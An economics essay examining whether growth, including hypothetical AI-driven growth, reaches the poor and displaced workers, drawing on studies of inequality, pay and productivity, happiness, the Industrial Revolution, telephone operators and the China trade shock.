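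Poor people in Asia still gained more, because Asian economies grew much faster. For example, if average income grows by 7% a year and the incomes of the poor grow 0.6 times as fast, the poor gain 4.2% a year. With average growth of 2.5% and a ratio of 1.2, they gain only 3%. Fast growth can therefore make up for an unequal split, as the growth argument requires, but a government can't rely on a favourable split. Dollar and Kraay acknowledged in 2001 that economists knew relatively little about what changes the poorest fifth's share.

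These studies also compare the poorest fifth at one date with the poorest fifth at another, but the people in that group change. Suppose a laid-off accountant drops from the middle of the income scale to the bottom fifth, while a young cleaner moves out of it. The bottom fifth's average income could rise even though the accountant had lost most of his income. Martin Ravallion of the World Bank made this point in 2001, when he argued for looking beyond averages.

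### Why the same growth cuts poverty by different amounts

The charity Oxfam thought it obvious that growth was good for the poor. But in *Growth with equity is good for the poor*, it argued that even if everyone's income rose by the same percentage, more unequal countries would have to grow faster to give the poor the same gain in income.

How much growth reduces poverty depends on how unequal a country is and on whether inequality is rising or falling. Ravallion estimated in 2004 that a 1% rise in average income cuts the poverty rate by about 4.3% in the most equal countries but by only 0.6% in the most unequal. In his 2001 study of developing countries, poverty in growing economies typically fell by about 10% a year where inequality fell, but by about 1% a year where it rose.

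François Bourguignon, the World Bank's chief economist from 2003 to 2007, showed that much of this variation is arithmetic. If incomes follow the lognormal curve, which fits most countries fairly well,

share of people in poverty = N( ln(z / μ) / σ + σ / 2 )

where z is the poverty line, μ is average income, σ measures how spread out incomes are, and N gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table uses the formula to show what happens when everyone's income grows by 10%.

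| Average income | Gini | Poverty before | Poverty after | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the poverty line | 0.3 | 15.9% | 12.0% | 24% |
| 2 times the poverty line | 0.5 | 40.1% | 36.3% | 9% |
| 4 times the poverty line | 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 4 times the poverty line | 0.5 | 16.4% | 14.1% | 14% |

The percentages exaggerate the difference between the first two countries. In both, growth lifts nearly 4 people in every 100 out of poverty. The unequal country looks worse mainly because it started with many more poor people.

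A modest rise in inequality can cancel the reduction in poverty that growth would otherwise bring. In the first country, if the Gini rose from 0.30 to about 0.33 while average income grew by 10%, poverty would not fall. Inequality has seldom moved enough to do this. Katy Bergstrom's 2020 World Bank study of 135 countries found that changes in average income explained most changes in poverty, largely because average incomes moved much more than inequality did. She also found that a 1% fall in inequality typically cuts poverty by more than a 1% rise in average income. If AI changes how income is shared more abruptly than past growth did, the historical pattern will be a less reliable guide to its effect on poverty.

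### Does American pay still follow productivity?

Most working-age people in rich countries rely on pay, so their living standards depend heavily on whether pay rises when workers produce more. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculated in 2015 that American productivity had risen by about 72% since 1973, while the median worker's hourly pay, including benefits, had risen by about 9% after inflation. Many people concluded that pay had decoupled from productivity. VoxEU's *Link between US pay and productivity* quotes Bivens and Mishel as writing that faster productivity growth would not bring broad pay rises without policies to "reconnect" pay and productivity.

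In *Productivity and Pay*, Stansbury and Summers (2017) accepted that the gap had widened but disputed that conclusion. If bargaining power, trade or something else reduces annual pay growth by one percentage point, pay stands still when productivity grows by 1% and rises by 2% when productivity grows by 3%. The gap widens by the same amount in both cases, but workers are much better off in the second.

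Stansbury and Summers compared periods of faster and slower productivity growth in the United States, allowing for unemployment. They estimated that between 1973 and 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. The gap between productivity and pay did not widen faster when productivity was growing faster, which is evidence against the theory that technology alone caused the gap.

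If that link held and AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, a worker on $60,000 would, after ten years, earn roughly $2,100 to $3,100 more a year than without AI. That gain is small compared with what she would lose in a layoff.

The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* objected that some of the results became much weaker with a slightly different measure of unemployment. This matters because when productivity and pay both grew quickly in the late 1990s, unemployment was also very low, so employers had to compete for staff. If pay rose because labour was scarce, productivity growth that came with heavy job losses might not raise it.

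*Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers, 2021), the most recent study of the question, examined separately whether typical pay had kept up with productivity and whether pay grew faster when productivity did. Typical pay had fallen well behind productivity in both countries, which the study attributed to growing inequality between workers and a fall in labour's share of income. Faster productivity growth still went with faster pay growth, more clearly in the United States than in Canada. This evidence favours the view that productivity growth helped American workers, but that other forces offset much of the benefit.

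### How much went to the top?

Economists also disagree about how much of America's growth went to the richest people. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a large rise in the top 1%'s share of income. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) finds a much smaller rise, which nearly disappears once taxes and government benefits are counted. Auten works at the US Treasury, and Splinter at the congressional committee that analyses tax bills. The table combines both sides' estimates, some of them taken from Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*.

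| Top 1%'s share of national income | Before tax, 2019 | After tax and benefits, 1960 | After tax and benefits, 2019 | Rise after tax and benefits, 1979–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketty and colleagues | 19.0% | 9% | 15% | 6.6 points |
| Auten and Splinter | 13.8% | 8% | 9% | 1.4 points |

The 5.2-point gap in the first column is nearly $1 trillion a year. Both sides start from the same tax returns, which show the top 1%'s share of income, excluding capital gains, rising from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019. But tax returns cover only 58% of national income. The rest is income that the law exempts, that people hide, or that no one receives as cash, so researchers have to decide who received it.

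In a comment that shares Auten and Splinter's title, *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace three-quarters of the difference to eight such decisions. The one with the largest effect involves partnerships, a common form of private business. Suppose a property partnership earns $10 million and spends it all on equipment that will last ten years. Tax law may let it deduct the whole $10 million at once, so the partners report no income, even though the equipment loses only about $1 million of its value in the first year. The other $9 million is income that doesn't appear on any individual's tax return.

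This untaxed partnership income came to 2.2% of national income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign it according to the profits and losses that partners report, which gives 65% of it to the top 1%. Auten and Splinter assign it according to depreciation and similar deductions on individual tax returns, which gives the top 1% only 11%. But 95% of those deductions come from businesses other than partnerships, mostly one-person firms such as those of ride-share drivers. Piketty and colleagues seem to have the better case on this item, because one-person firms have almost no such untaxed income.

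Other differences are about what should count as income. Auten and Splinter treat half of government spending on services such as defence, police, roads and schools as an equal payment to every resident, worth about $4,500 each in 2019. Piketty and colleagues add this spending in a way that leaves each group's share of income unchanged. Public services benefit people who pay little for them, but a laid-off worker can't use that benefit to pay the rent.

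The two sides have also argued for years about tax evasion. In a reply published in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter said both sides agreed that hidden income should barely change the top 1%'s share, but that his opponents' method raised it by about 1.5 percentage points. In *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, Iselin and Reck (2024) answered that random audits miss about two-thirds of estimated hidden income and that Auten and Splinter's results depend on what they assume about it. Piketty and colleagues now say that evasion accounts for only 5% of the disagreement over the trend.

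Outside experts have not concluded that either side is right. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, revisit the basic questions of what income is and how to measure inequality. Kopczuk had earlier told The Economist, in *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the competing papers were giving "(wide) bounds for where the truth might be". According to Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*, both sides agree that inequality dipped in the 1970s and then rose, even after taxes and benefits.

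Auten and Splinter's estimates are more encouraging for the growth argument because they show real incomes rising in every income group. But Auten and Splinter attribute this partly to larger government benefits and more progressive taxes. If they are right, the United States spread its growth broadly with the help of redistribution.

### Children and their parents

*The fading American dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2017) measures living standards differently, by comparing Americans' household income at around age 30 with their parents' at about the same age, before tax and adjusted for inflation. The share who earned more than their parents fell from 92% of children born in 1940 to 50% of those born in 1984.

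Chetty and colleagues used tax records to link more than 10 million children born in the 1980s to their parents. No such links exist for earlier generations, so they assumed that a child's chances of moving up or down the income ranking had stayed the same. This assumption hardly matters for people born in 1940, because incomes had grown so much that someone whose parents were at the 80th percentile needed to reach only the 14th percentile of his own generation to out-earn them. Even under the least favourable assumptions they considered plausible, 84% of that generation did better than their parents. Someone born in 1980 to parents at the 80th percentile had to reach the 74th percentile to do the same.

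Between the two generations, growth had slowed and inequality had risen. Chetty and colleagues estimated how much each mattered by changing one at a time for children born in 1980.

| Children | Annual growth per working-age family | How income is shared | Share earning more than their parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1980, actual | 1.5% | As in 2010 | 50% |
| Born in 1980, faster growth | 2.5% | As in 2010 | 62% |
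| Born in 1980, more equal sharing | 1.5% | As in 1970 | 80% |
| Born in 1940, actual | About 2.5% | As in 1970 | 92% |

Faster growth closes 29% of the gap between the generations, and more equal sharing closes 71%. The faster growth in the second row would have made the American economy 35% larger in 2010, the same increase as in the most extreme AI scenario that Dynan and colleagues modelled for the federal budget. Yet only 12 more children in every 100 would have had higher incomes than their parents, because so much of the extra income would have gone to people who already did.

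Enough growth could make up for unequal sharing. Chetty and colleagues calculate that more than 80% of children would out-earn their parents if the economy grew by over 6.4% a year for 30 years, with income shared as it was in 2010. The United States has not sustained such growth since the Second World War, but Amodei has predicted 10% a year. But even 10% might not be enough if AI also shifted income from workers to owners, since in the extreme case where one child received all the growth, nobody else would gain at any growth rate.

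Sharing growth more evenly can't raise living standards broadly on its own either, because there has to be some growth to share. VoxEU's *The fading American Dream*, a summary of the study, notes that distribution matters less when growth is very slow.

The size of the fall depends on how one measures income. Adjusting for smaller families puts the share of people born in 1984 who out-earned their parents at 60% instead of 50%. Also accounting for taxes and benefits and using a lower estimate of inflation raises it to 72%, compared with 96% for those born in 1940. But among men, the share earning more than their fathers fell from 95% to 41%. It was also easier for people born in 1940 to out-earn their parents, because many of those parents were earning little in the aftermath of the Depression.

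In 2024, Robert Manduca and colleagues tested the method of combining incomes and rankings against records that link parents with children in five countries. The method worked well, and its errors came mainly from unrepresentative income data. The missing family links are therefore unlikely to have produced the measured decline.

Taxes and benefits raised the share who overtook their parents by only about three percentage points in every generation. Redistribution could still help more than this suggests, because American benefits mostly go to people near the bottom, who may gain a lot without overtaking their parents. For example, someone who loses a $60,000 job and receives $15,000 in support still has a much lower income than a parent who earned $50,000.

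### Does GDP measure how well people live?

Income leaves out much of what matters to people. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) presents an index that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. It is based on a hypothetical person who will live for a year as a randomly chosen American, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, young or old. The index measures how much the American's consumption would have to change to make that prospect as attractive as living as a randomly chosen person in another country.

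On this measure, France's welfare was about 92% of the American level, although its GDP per person was only about 67%. French people consumed less, but they lived longer, worked fewer hours and had more equal incomes. Many developing countries did worse on the index than their GDP would suggest. Overall, GDP and welfare were still closely related. Jones and Klenow found that differences in mortality were the biggest reason the two diverged.

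GDP can understate progress when people live longer. Jean-Félix Brouillette, Jones and Klenow extended the index and estimated that the welfare of Black Americans rose 3.5-fold between 1984 and 2022, while average US consumption only doubled. If AI speeds up medical research, its benefits could also exceed measured growth, and they could reach people without jobs as long as those people could get the treatments.

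The index is a poor guide to the effects of job displacement, though. Jones and Klenow warn in their appendix that it doesn't capture transitions well, because it treats one year's conditions as if they would last. It also counts shorter working hours as a gain, though few people would see the free time that comes with unemployment as compensation for losing a career.

Another approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Richard Easterlin did this in 1974 and found what economists now call the Easterlin paradox. As *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2022) describes it, at any one time richer people and countries are happier, but happiness doesn't trend upwards as countries get richer.

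Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their income against other people's and against what they are used to. A pay rise is therefore more satisfying if their neighbours don't get one too. If this is right, a displaced clerk kept at her old income while everyone else's doubles would be less satisfied than before.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, challenged the paradox using many more surveys. They found that happiness generally did rise as countries grew, at roughly the rate that comparing rich and poor people would suggest. They also found no income level beyond which richer countries stopped getting happier. They concluded that absolute income matters a good deal and income relative to others matters less.

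Much of the argument since then has been about the right period to study. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it can follow GDP from year to year without rising in the long run. O'Connor (2026), Easterlin's co-author, argues in his review *The Easterlin Paradox* that only trends over at least ten years, compared across countries, can test the claim. He also excludes former communist countries whose surveys began after communism collapsed, because happiness there may have been recovering from the collapse.

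Easterlin and O'Connor applied these rules to as many as 123 countries and found no meaningful link between growth and happiness. On their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over that century, the extra growth would make a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, found that countries 2.7 times as rich are about 0.6 points happier on a scale of 0 to 10. The one-point gain is therefore, if anything, larger than the differences between countries would suggest, though the surveys used different questions and Easterlin and O'Connor's other estimates were smaller.

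Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven reached the opposite conclusion in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*. Using 118 sets of surveys in 48 countries, each covering at least 20 years, they found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness. O'Connor objects to studies that look at one country at a time. Almost every economy grows over several decades, and happiness rose in most countries, so the two will often rise together even if neither affects the other.

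Oparina and colleagues offer a possible compromise. Using surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, they found that growth raised happiness in poor countries. In rich countries, income had no significant effect once they adjusted for health, social support and similar factors. But that adjustment may hide some of growth's effect. Economics Observatory points out that income in poor countries also helps people indirectly, by improving their social wellbeing. Growth in rich countries could also help indirectly, for example by paying for hospitals.

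O'Connor also disputes the finding about poor countries. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, from below $1,000, while average life satisfaction fell. In India, satisfaction stagnated despite similarly strong growth. He argues that yearly figures like those Oparina and colleagues used mix short-term swings with long-term trends, and their data cover only eleven years.

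China may be the most instructive case for AI. Its economy grew very fast after 1990, but life satisfaction fell before recovering. Easterlin and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to rising unemployment and cuts in the welfare state. O'Connor also cites research by Mikucka and colleagues in which growth was more likely to raise happiness where inequality was stable or falling and people continued to trust one another. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier. Poor countries have good reason to want growth for its own sake, but a rich country whose growth came with mass unemployment could well become less satisfied.

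### When growth needs fewer workers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from economies in which most families lived on wages. Growth reached poor people largely because it raised demand for labour, the main thing they had to sell. Inequality falls in the later part of Kuznets's curve only because the last farm workers can find better-paid work in the cities.

If AI instead made an economy 34% larger while the labour share fell from 60% to 45%, as in Tabarrok's break-even calculation, total pay would stay the same. The poorest fifth would gain nothing if they lived entirely on pay and kept their share of it. Under the historical pattern Dollar and Kraay found, their income would have risen by 34%.

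In rich countries, many of the poorest people already live on pensions and benefits, so a fall in the labour share would affect them less. But American pensions rise only with prices after retirement, so they would still fall behind a fast-growing economy.

The link between pay and productivity may be an even less reliable guide. Stansbury and Summers asked in their title whether the link had broken. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted their finding for the past but answered "not yet" rather than "no", arguing that technology had not yet been the main cause of inequality but could become so.

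Even if pay rose exactly in line with productivity, that would not show whether people without jobs were better off. Suppose five workers earn $20, $25, $30, $40 and $60 an hour, so the median is $30. If AI replaces the two lowest-paid, the median rises to $40 without anyone getting a raise. Productivity would probably rise too, since the remaining workers produce more on average. Judging by median pay, workers could then appear to be sharing in the growth, even though two of the five had lost their income.

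The findings about distribution apply better to AI-driven growth because they are mostly arithmetic. Whether people or machines produce the extra income, growth lifts fewer people out of poverty if inequality rises, and fewer children end up with higher incomes than their parents if most of the gain goes to families at the top. These effects would be stronger if more income went to owners of capital, since ownership is much more concentrated than pay.

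Growth that needs fewer workers has only partial precedents. Wages lagged behind output in the early Industrial Revolution, but factories still needed many workers. Oil states are a closer precedent, because oil brings in a lot of money with few workers, and the government largely decides who receives it.

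## What happened to displaced workers when earlier changes made their countries richer?

The Industrial Revolution eventually made British workers much richer, but many who lost their trades to machines did not live to benefit. Economists have also traced what happened to American telephone operators after automatic switches replaced them, and to American factory towns after Chinese imports surged in the early 2000s. The national gain, the losses and the help people received differed greatly among the three cases.

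### Did British wages lag behind output?

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) argued in *Engels' pause* that Engels was largely right. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, while the average real wage rose by 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40% by the mid-nineteenth century. Workers caught up later, between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

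Allen's explanation is that the new machines, and the growing cities around them, required far more capital than Britain had. The shortage pushed the return on capital from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners invested part of these profits, and once there was enough capital, wages rose in line with output. On this account, a heavy tax on profits in 1810 would have helped workers at the time but delayed the investment that later raised wages. This is a serious historical argument for letting growth come first. But the owners' personal spending could have been taxed without reducing their investment, and wages recovered too late to help most people who were adults in 1800.

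Other historians dispute Allen's figures. Gregory Clark thinks that pay rose faster than Allen estimates and output grew more slowly, which would mean that workers gained the most. Allen replies that Clark's own wage series also shows a pause in wage growth, and that Clark overestimated national income in 1801, which makes later growth look slower than it was.

Historians usually estimate a year's pay by multiplying a day's wage by 250 working days. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) instead uses 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year, and finds higher incomes during the Industrial Revolution than the usual method gives. The data also imply that people were by then working well over 300 days a year. Someone who goes from 250 days to 300 at the same daily wage earns 20% more but gives up 50 days off. Part of the extra income may therefore come from working more days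 rather than from better pay.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeats Allen's comparison using newer output figures and a price index that Allen had revised. The gap between output and pay shrinks but doesn't disappear. Crafts also lists the two higher estimates of pay but sees no good reason to prefer them.

| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real pay |
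|---|---|---|
| Allen | Up 46% | Up 12% |
| Crafts, with newer output figures | Up 38% | Up 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | n/a | Up 35% |
| Clark | n/a | Up 46.5% |

Crafts's other objection concerns prices. Historians measure how well workers lived by comparing wages with the cost of what workers bought, mainly food and housing. But to measure how employers and workers divided the income from production, they need to compare wages with the price of what workers made. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, so wages kept up with output far better on the second comparison. Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also grew, at the expense of landowners.

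Population was also growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Crafts calculates that in earlier times population growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so the new technology may have prevented a fall in pay rather than caused the stagnation. He concludes that economists looking for a case of rapid automation shrinking labour's share "must look elsewhere".

The evidence still favours some lag in living standards, but less strongly than Engels's account suggests. Slow productivity growth may explain Britain's slow wage growth as much as unequal sharing of the gains does. Even on Allen's figures, output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year between 1780 and 1840, far below what proponents of the growth argument expect from AI.

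### The weavers and the poor law

The disagreement about averages hardly affects the case of the hand-loom weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines transformed cotton in two stages. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. Many people who spun at home lost their work to machines, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn. Many former spinners became weavers, and for about twenty years the trade paid well.

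Then the power loom automated weaving too. Real wages for hand-loom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The number of hand weavers was still growing in those years, so overcrowding in the trade probably explains part of the fall. Over the following decades, factories replaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers with a smaller number of loom operators on lower pay.

Many economists of the day had seen displaced spinners find new work quickly and wrongly expected all machinery to be as painless. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, assured Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him.

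The weavers had little power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demonstrate for political reform, and the authorities broke up the crowd by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Under Britain's Poor Law, each parish taxed property to help residents who could not support themselves. According to Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, spending on relief rose from 1% of GDP in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20. That peak is a slightly larger share of GDP than the United States spent on unemployment benefits in 2020, although Britain was a far poorer country.

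Relatively little of this money reached the textile districts. In 1802–03, 15% to 23% of people in the grain-growing counties of the south received relief, compared with under 10% in the north. Some of the spending helped employers. Large farmers, who controlled many rural parishes, laid off workers in winter and let the parish support them until the harvest, so shopkeepers and small farmers paid part of the cost.

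In 1834 Parliament reformed poor relief to discourage able-bodied people from claiming it, and parishes built workhouses where the poor had to live to get help. The reformers also deliberately reduced allowances for large families. Relief spending per head of the population fell by 43% in real terms between 1831 and 1841, while economic growth was speeding up. *The new poor law and the health of the population* estimates that the cuts raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8% to 10% and reduced rural life expectancy by 2% to 4%.

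Britain spent the largest share of its income on relief before most of the growth arrived, and that share fell as the country became richer. Wages eventually rose with output, but too late to be much help to a weaver who had lost his trade in 1815.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, women connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were operators. The cost of their work rose quickly as the network grew, because every new subscriber added many possible connections. So AT&T began installing mechanical switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves.

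Telephone exchanges changed from manual to mechanical switching within a few minutes, when engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that made the change by 1940 with cities that had not yet done so. It concentrates on cities with up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. The number of young women working as operators in these cities immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

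Young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell across the local economy, though wage data from the period are limited.

Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next, including those who had married and changed their names. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities with and without the new switches.

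Ten years later, women operators who had been over 25 when the study began were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. Their occupations paid roughly 5% less, based on women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, so this figure leaves out any drop in a woman's pay relative to others in the same occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the average effects are smaller because many women of the period left work as they got older. The telephone exchange had been one of the few places where women who wanted a career could have one.

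Telephone operators seem to have received little compensation. The United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935, and help often depended on the telephone companies, which asked local businesses to look for openings. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 operators in two cities. A year after the change, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and 33 had found work in other industries, often at lower pay. The other 27, about a third, were not back at work.

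The country also gained little, since Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial telephones did little to raise productivity. The new jobs for young women therefore did not come from growth the switches had created. Their evidence suggests that other employers found uses for workers the telephone company no longer needed. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

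This recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and had low demand during the Great Depression. A strong economy can therefore help people find new work, whatever makes it grow. But even where enough new jobs appeared, most of the benefit went to women who had never been operators.

### Imports from China

Chinese competition eliminated at least 1.5 million manufacturing jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2007. For buyers, trade works much like a new machine, because both let them get the same product for less. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated that the country as a whole gained slightly, partly because American firms could buy cheaper parts and materials. The China shock, as economists call it, may therefore have passed the compensation test.

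Little of that gain reached the people who had lost the most. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas whose industries competed with Chinese imports to areas whose industries didn't. Employment and pay fell in the exposed areas. Government payments to residents there rose, but replaced only a small part of the lost income. Most of the extra money came through general programmes such as disability benefits and healthcare, and very little came through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade.

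Employment in most of these places eventually recovered. But according to a 2025 study by Autor and co-authors, which Dynan and colleagues cite, almost all of the recovery came from people new to the local workforce. Suppose a town's furniture factory closes and 1,000 people lose their jobs. Ten years later the town has 1,000 new jobs in hospitals and warehouses, but young people and newcomers hold 900 of them. Employment has fully recovered, even though most of the furniture workers have not found work there.

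The telephone operators had a similar experience, which shows why national statistics are a limited guide to what happens to displaced workers. If AI eliminates office jobs and total employment then returns to its old level, that will be good news for people entering work, but it won't show that the workers who lost those jobs have recovered.

### What a lost job costs

People who lose a stable job often earn less for many years, even after they find another. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan documented this in 1993, and later studies have confirmed it. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that the losses are much larger when people are laid off while unemployment is high. That matters for AI because firms tend to automate most during recessions.

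Losing a job to technology seems particularly costly. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate by Braxton and Taska that technological change accounts for nearly half of the average fall in earnings after a job loss. New jobs in a person's old occupation may require skills she doesn't have, so she takes a lower-paid job in another occupation. A 2026 study by Mei and Rindels found that workers who lost their jobs to technology had larger long-term losses than other laid-off workers.

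Temporary support covers only a small part of such a loss. Suppose an accountant earning $60,000 a year is out of work for six months, then takes a job at $48,000 and keeps it for 15 years. The lower pay alone costs her $180,000. Unemployment benefit at half her old pay would pay her $15,000, and TAA's wage insurance would have paid her at most $10,000 after she found the new job. A society could make up the difference in cash, but none of the three groups of workers received anything close to it.

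Losing a job can also damage people's health. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that men who had worked for the same employer for years were much more likely to die in the year after losing their jobs than similar men who kept theirs. The difference shrank over time but lasted at least twenty years.

Whole communities can suffer too. Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Notowidigdo and Steven Shi studied areas exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which opened trade with Mexico and Canada in 1994. Their 2026 paper found that death rates in those areas rose and stayed higher for the next 15 years, especially among working-age men. They found a similar effect from Chinese imports. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott had already found that fatal drug overdoses increased more in the counties facing the most Chinese competition.

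These studies measure deaths among everyone in an area, including people who kept their jobs. Some of the harm may have come from falling house prices or weaker local services, so a better benefit for laid-off workers might not have prevented all of it. Job losses don't always have such severe effects. In Austria, plant closures led to more spending on antidepressants and more men hospitalized for mental health problems, but Dynan and colleagues describe the effects as small. Austria's universal health insurance may have helped, although the Austrian study looked mainly at medical treatment rather than deaths.

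### Can money replace what a job gives?

Children died when parishes cut Poor Law payments, which shows how much cash matters to people with little else. But work can provide things that cash does not. In the experiment mentioned earlier, which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone.

People in a refugee camp have very little to do, so a job may be worth more to them than to someone with a home, a family nearby and hobbies. The experiment was also short. It is still strong evidence because Hussam and colleagues assigned the jobs at random, so the people who worked were not simply happier to begin with.

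Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that Germans who had been unemployed for a long time became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no work, and the improvement didn't depend on a higher income. People who retired straight from a job showed little change. The likely explanation is that society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work.

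If so, unemployment hurts partly because people are ashamed of it, and the form of support matters as well as the amount. A payment that everyone receives, or an early pension for people near the end of their careers, might hurt less than a benefit that recipients must keep justifying. Such support would help a 60-year-old accountant more than a 30-year-old one, who is unlikely to see herself as retired. It also wouldn't replace the colleagues and daily routine of a job.

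Not every job is good for the person who does it. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the historian E. P. Thompson's argument that the move into factories took away much of textile workers' independence. Weavers at home had set their own hours, while factory workers had long, monotonous days under close supervision. Telephone operators lost jobs that many of them had considered more interesting and better paid than factory work. Support that pushes people into any available work could therefore give them a wage again without the independence or interest of their old jobs.

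### How AI could differ

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examined why AT&T took nearly a century to convert its telephone network to automatic switches, a technology from the 1880s. By 1940 about 60% of the telephones in its system had dials, and it converted the last ones in 1978. The change required new equipment in every exchange and a new telephone for every customer. An AI company, by contrast, can make a better model available to all its customers on the same day, although many firms will still take years to reorganise their work around it.

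More people lose their jobs when employers' need for workers falls quickly. Suppose 4% of the people in an occupation retire or leave it every year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation can shrink by a third in ten years without layoffs. If employers need a third fewer people after only two years, about 8% will have left by then, and another quarter of the original workforce will lose their jobs. Telephone companies could cut operator jobs with fewer layoffs than most employers could, because up to 40% of operators left every year anyway.

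Feigenbaum and Gross argued in 2024 that telephone operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk from automation today, and that few single technologies now threaten such a large group. They compared the share of employed women who were operators with the share of all workers who are now cashiers or customer service workers. AI has become much more capable since then, and one system can now do parts of many jobs.

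Displaced workers could find it harder to get new work if AI affects many jobs at once. Displaced spinners could become weavers, and women who might once have become telephone operators could become typists, because those jobs had not yet been automated. If AI improves at customer service, bookkeeping and routine legal work at the same time, a clerk who loses one of these jobs can't easily move to another. New kinds of work would help only if AI did not learn to do them just as quickly.

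Many of the workers most exposed to AI are in a fairly good position to adapt. Manning and Aguirre (2026), whose study Dynan and colleagues cite, estimated that people in more exposed occupations tended to be better able to move to other work. But millions of exposed workers would still struggle, many of them in clerical and administrative jobs.

AI's effects will probably also be less concentrated in particular places than those of Chinese imports. When a factory town loses its main employer, its shops lose customers and the council loses tax revenue, so more people can lose their jobs. Office workers live all over the country, so fewer towns should decline in this way. Moving away would also help less, though. After the switchboards closed, operators became more likely to move, and many other cities still connected calls by hand, but an accountant whose work AI has taken over would find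 the same software in every city.

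## Do richer societies share more with those who lose work?

The weavers, the telephone operators and the American factory workers all received little of what their countries gained. Supporters of the growth argument often expect a richer society to share more. Khosla, for example, predicts that abundance will make people more willing to redistribute. Rich countries spend far more on people who need help than they used to, but most of the money goes to the old and the sick.

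### Two centuries of social spending

The German economist Adolph Wagner argued in the late nineteenth century that governments take up a growing share of the economy as countries get richer, a claim known as Wagner's law. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, doubts that it is a true law but quotes the economist Andreas Bergh, who calls the link between income and the size of the public sector "an important regularity".

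In *Social spending and the welfare state*, the economic historian Peter Lindert compiled figures for public spending on pensions, health, unemployment, family benefits and housing since 1820. The table shows some of these figures as shares of GDP.

| | 1880 | 1930 | 1960 | 2010 | Old age and health, 2010 | Unemployment and job programmes, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.9% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 22.4% | 13.9% | 0.8% |
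| France | 0.5% | 1.1% | 13.4% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 2.7% |
| Germany | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% | 25.9% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
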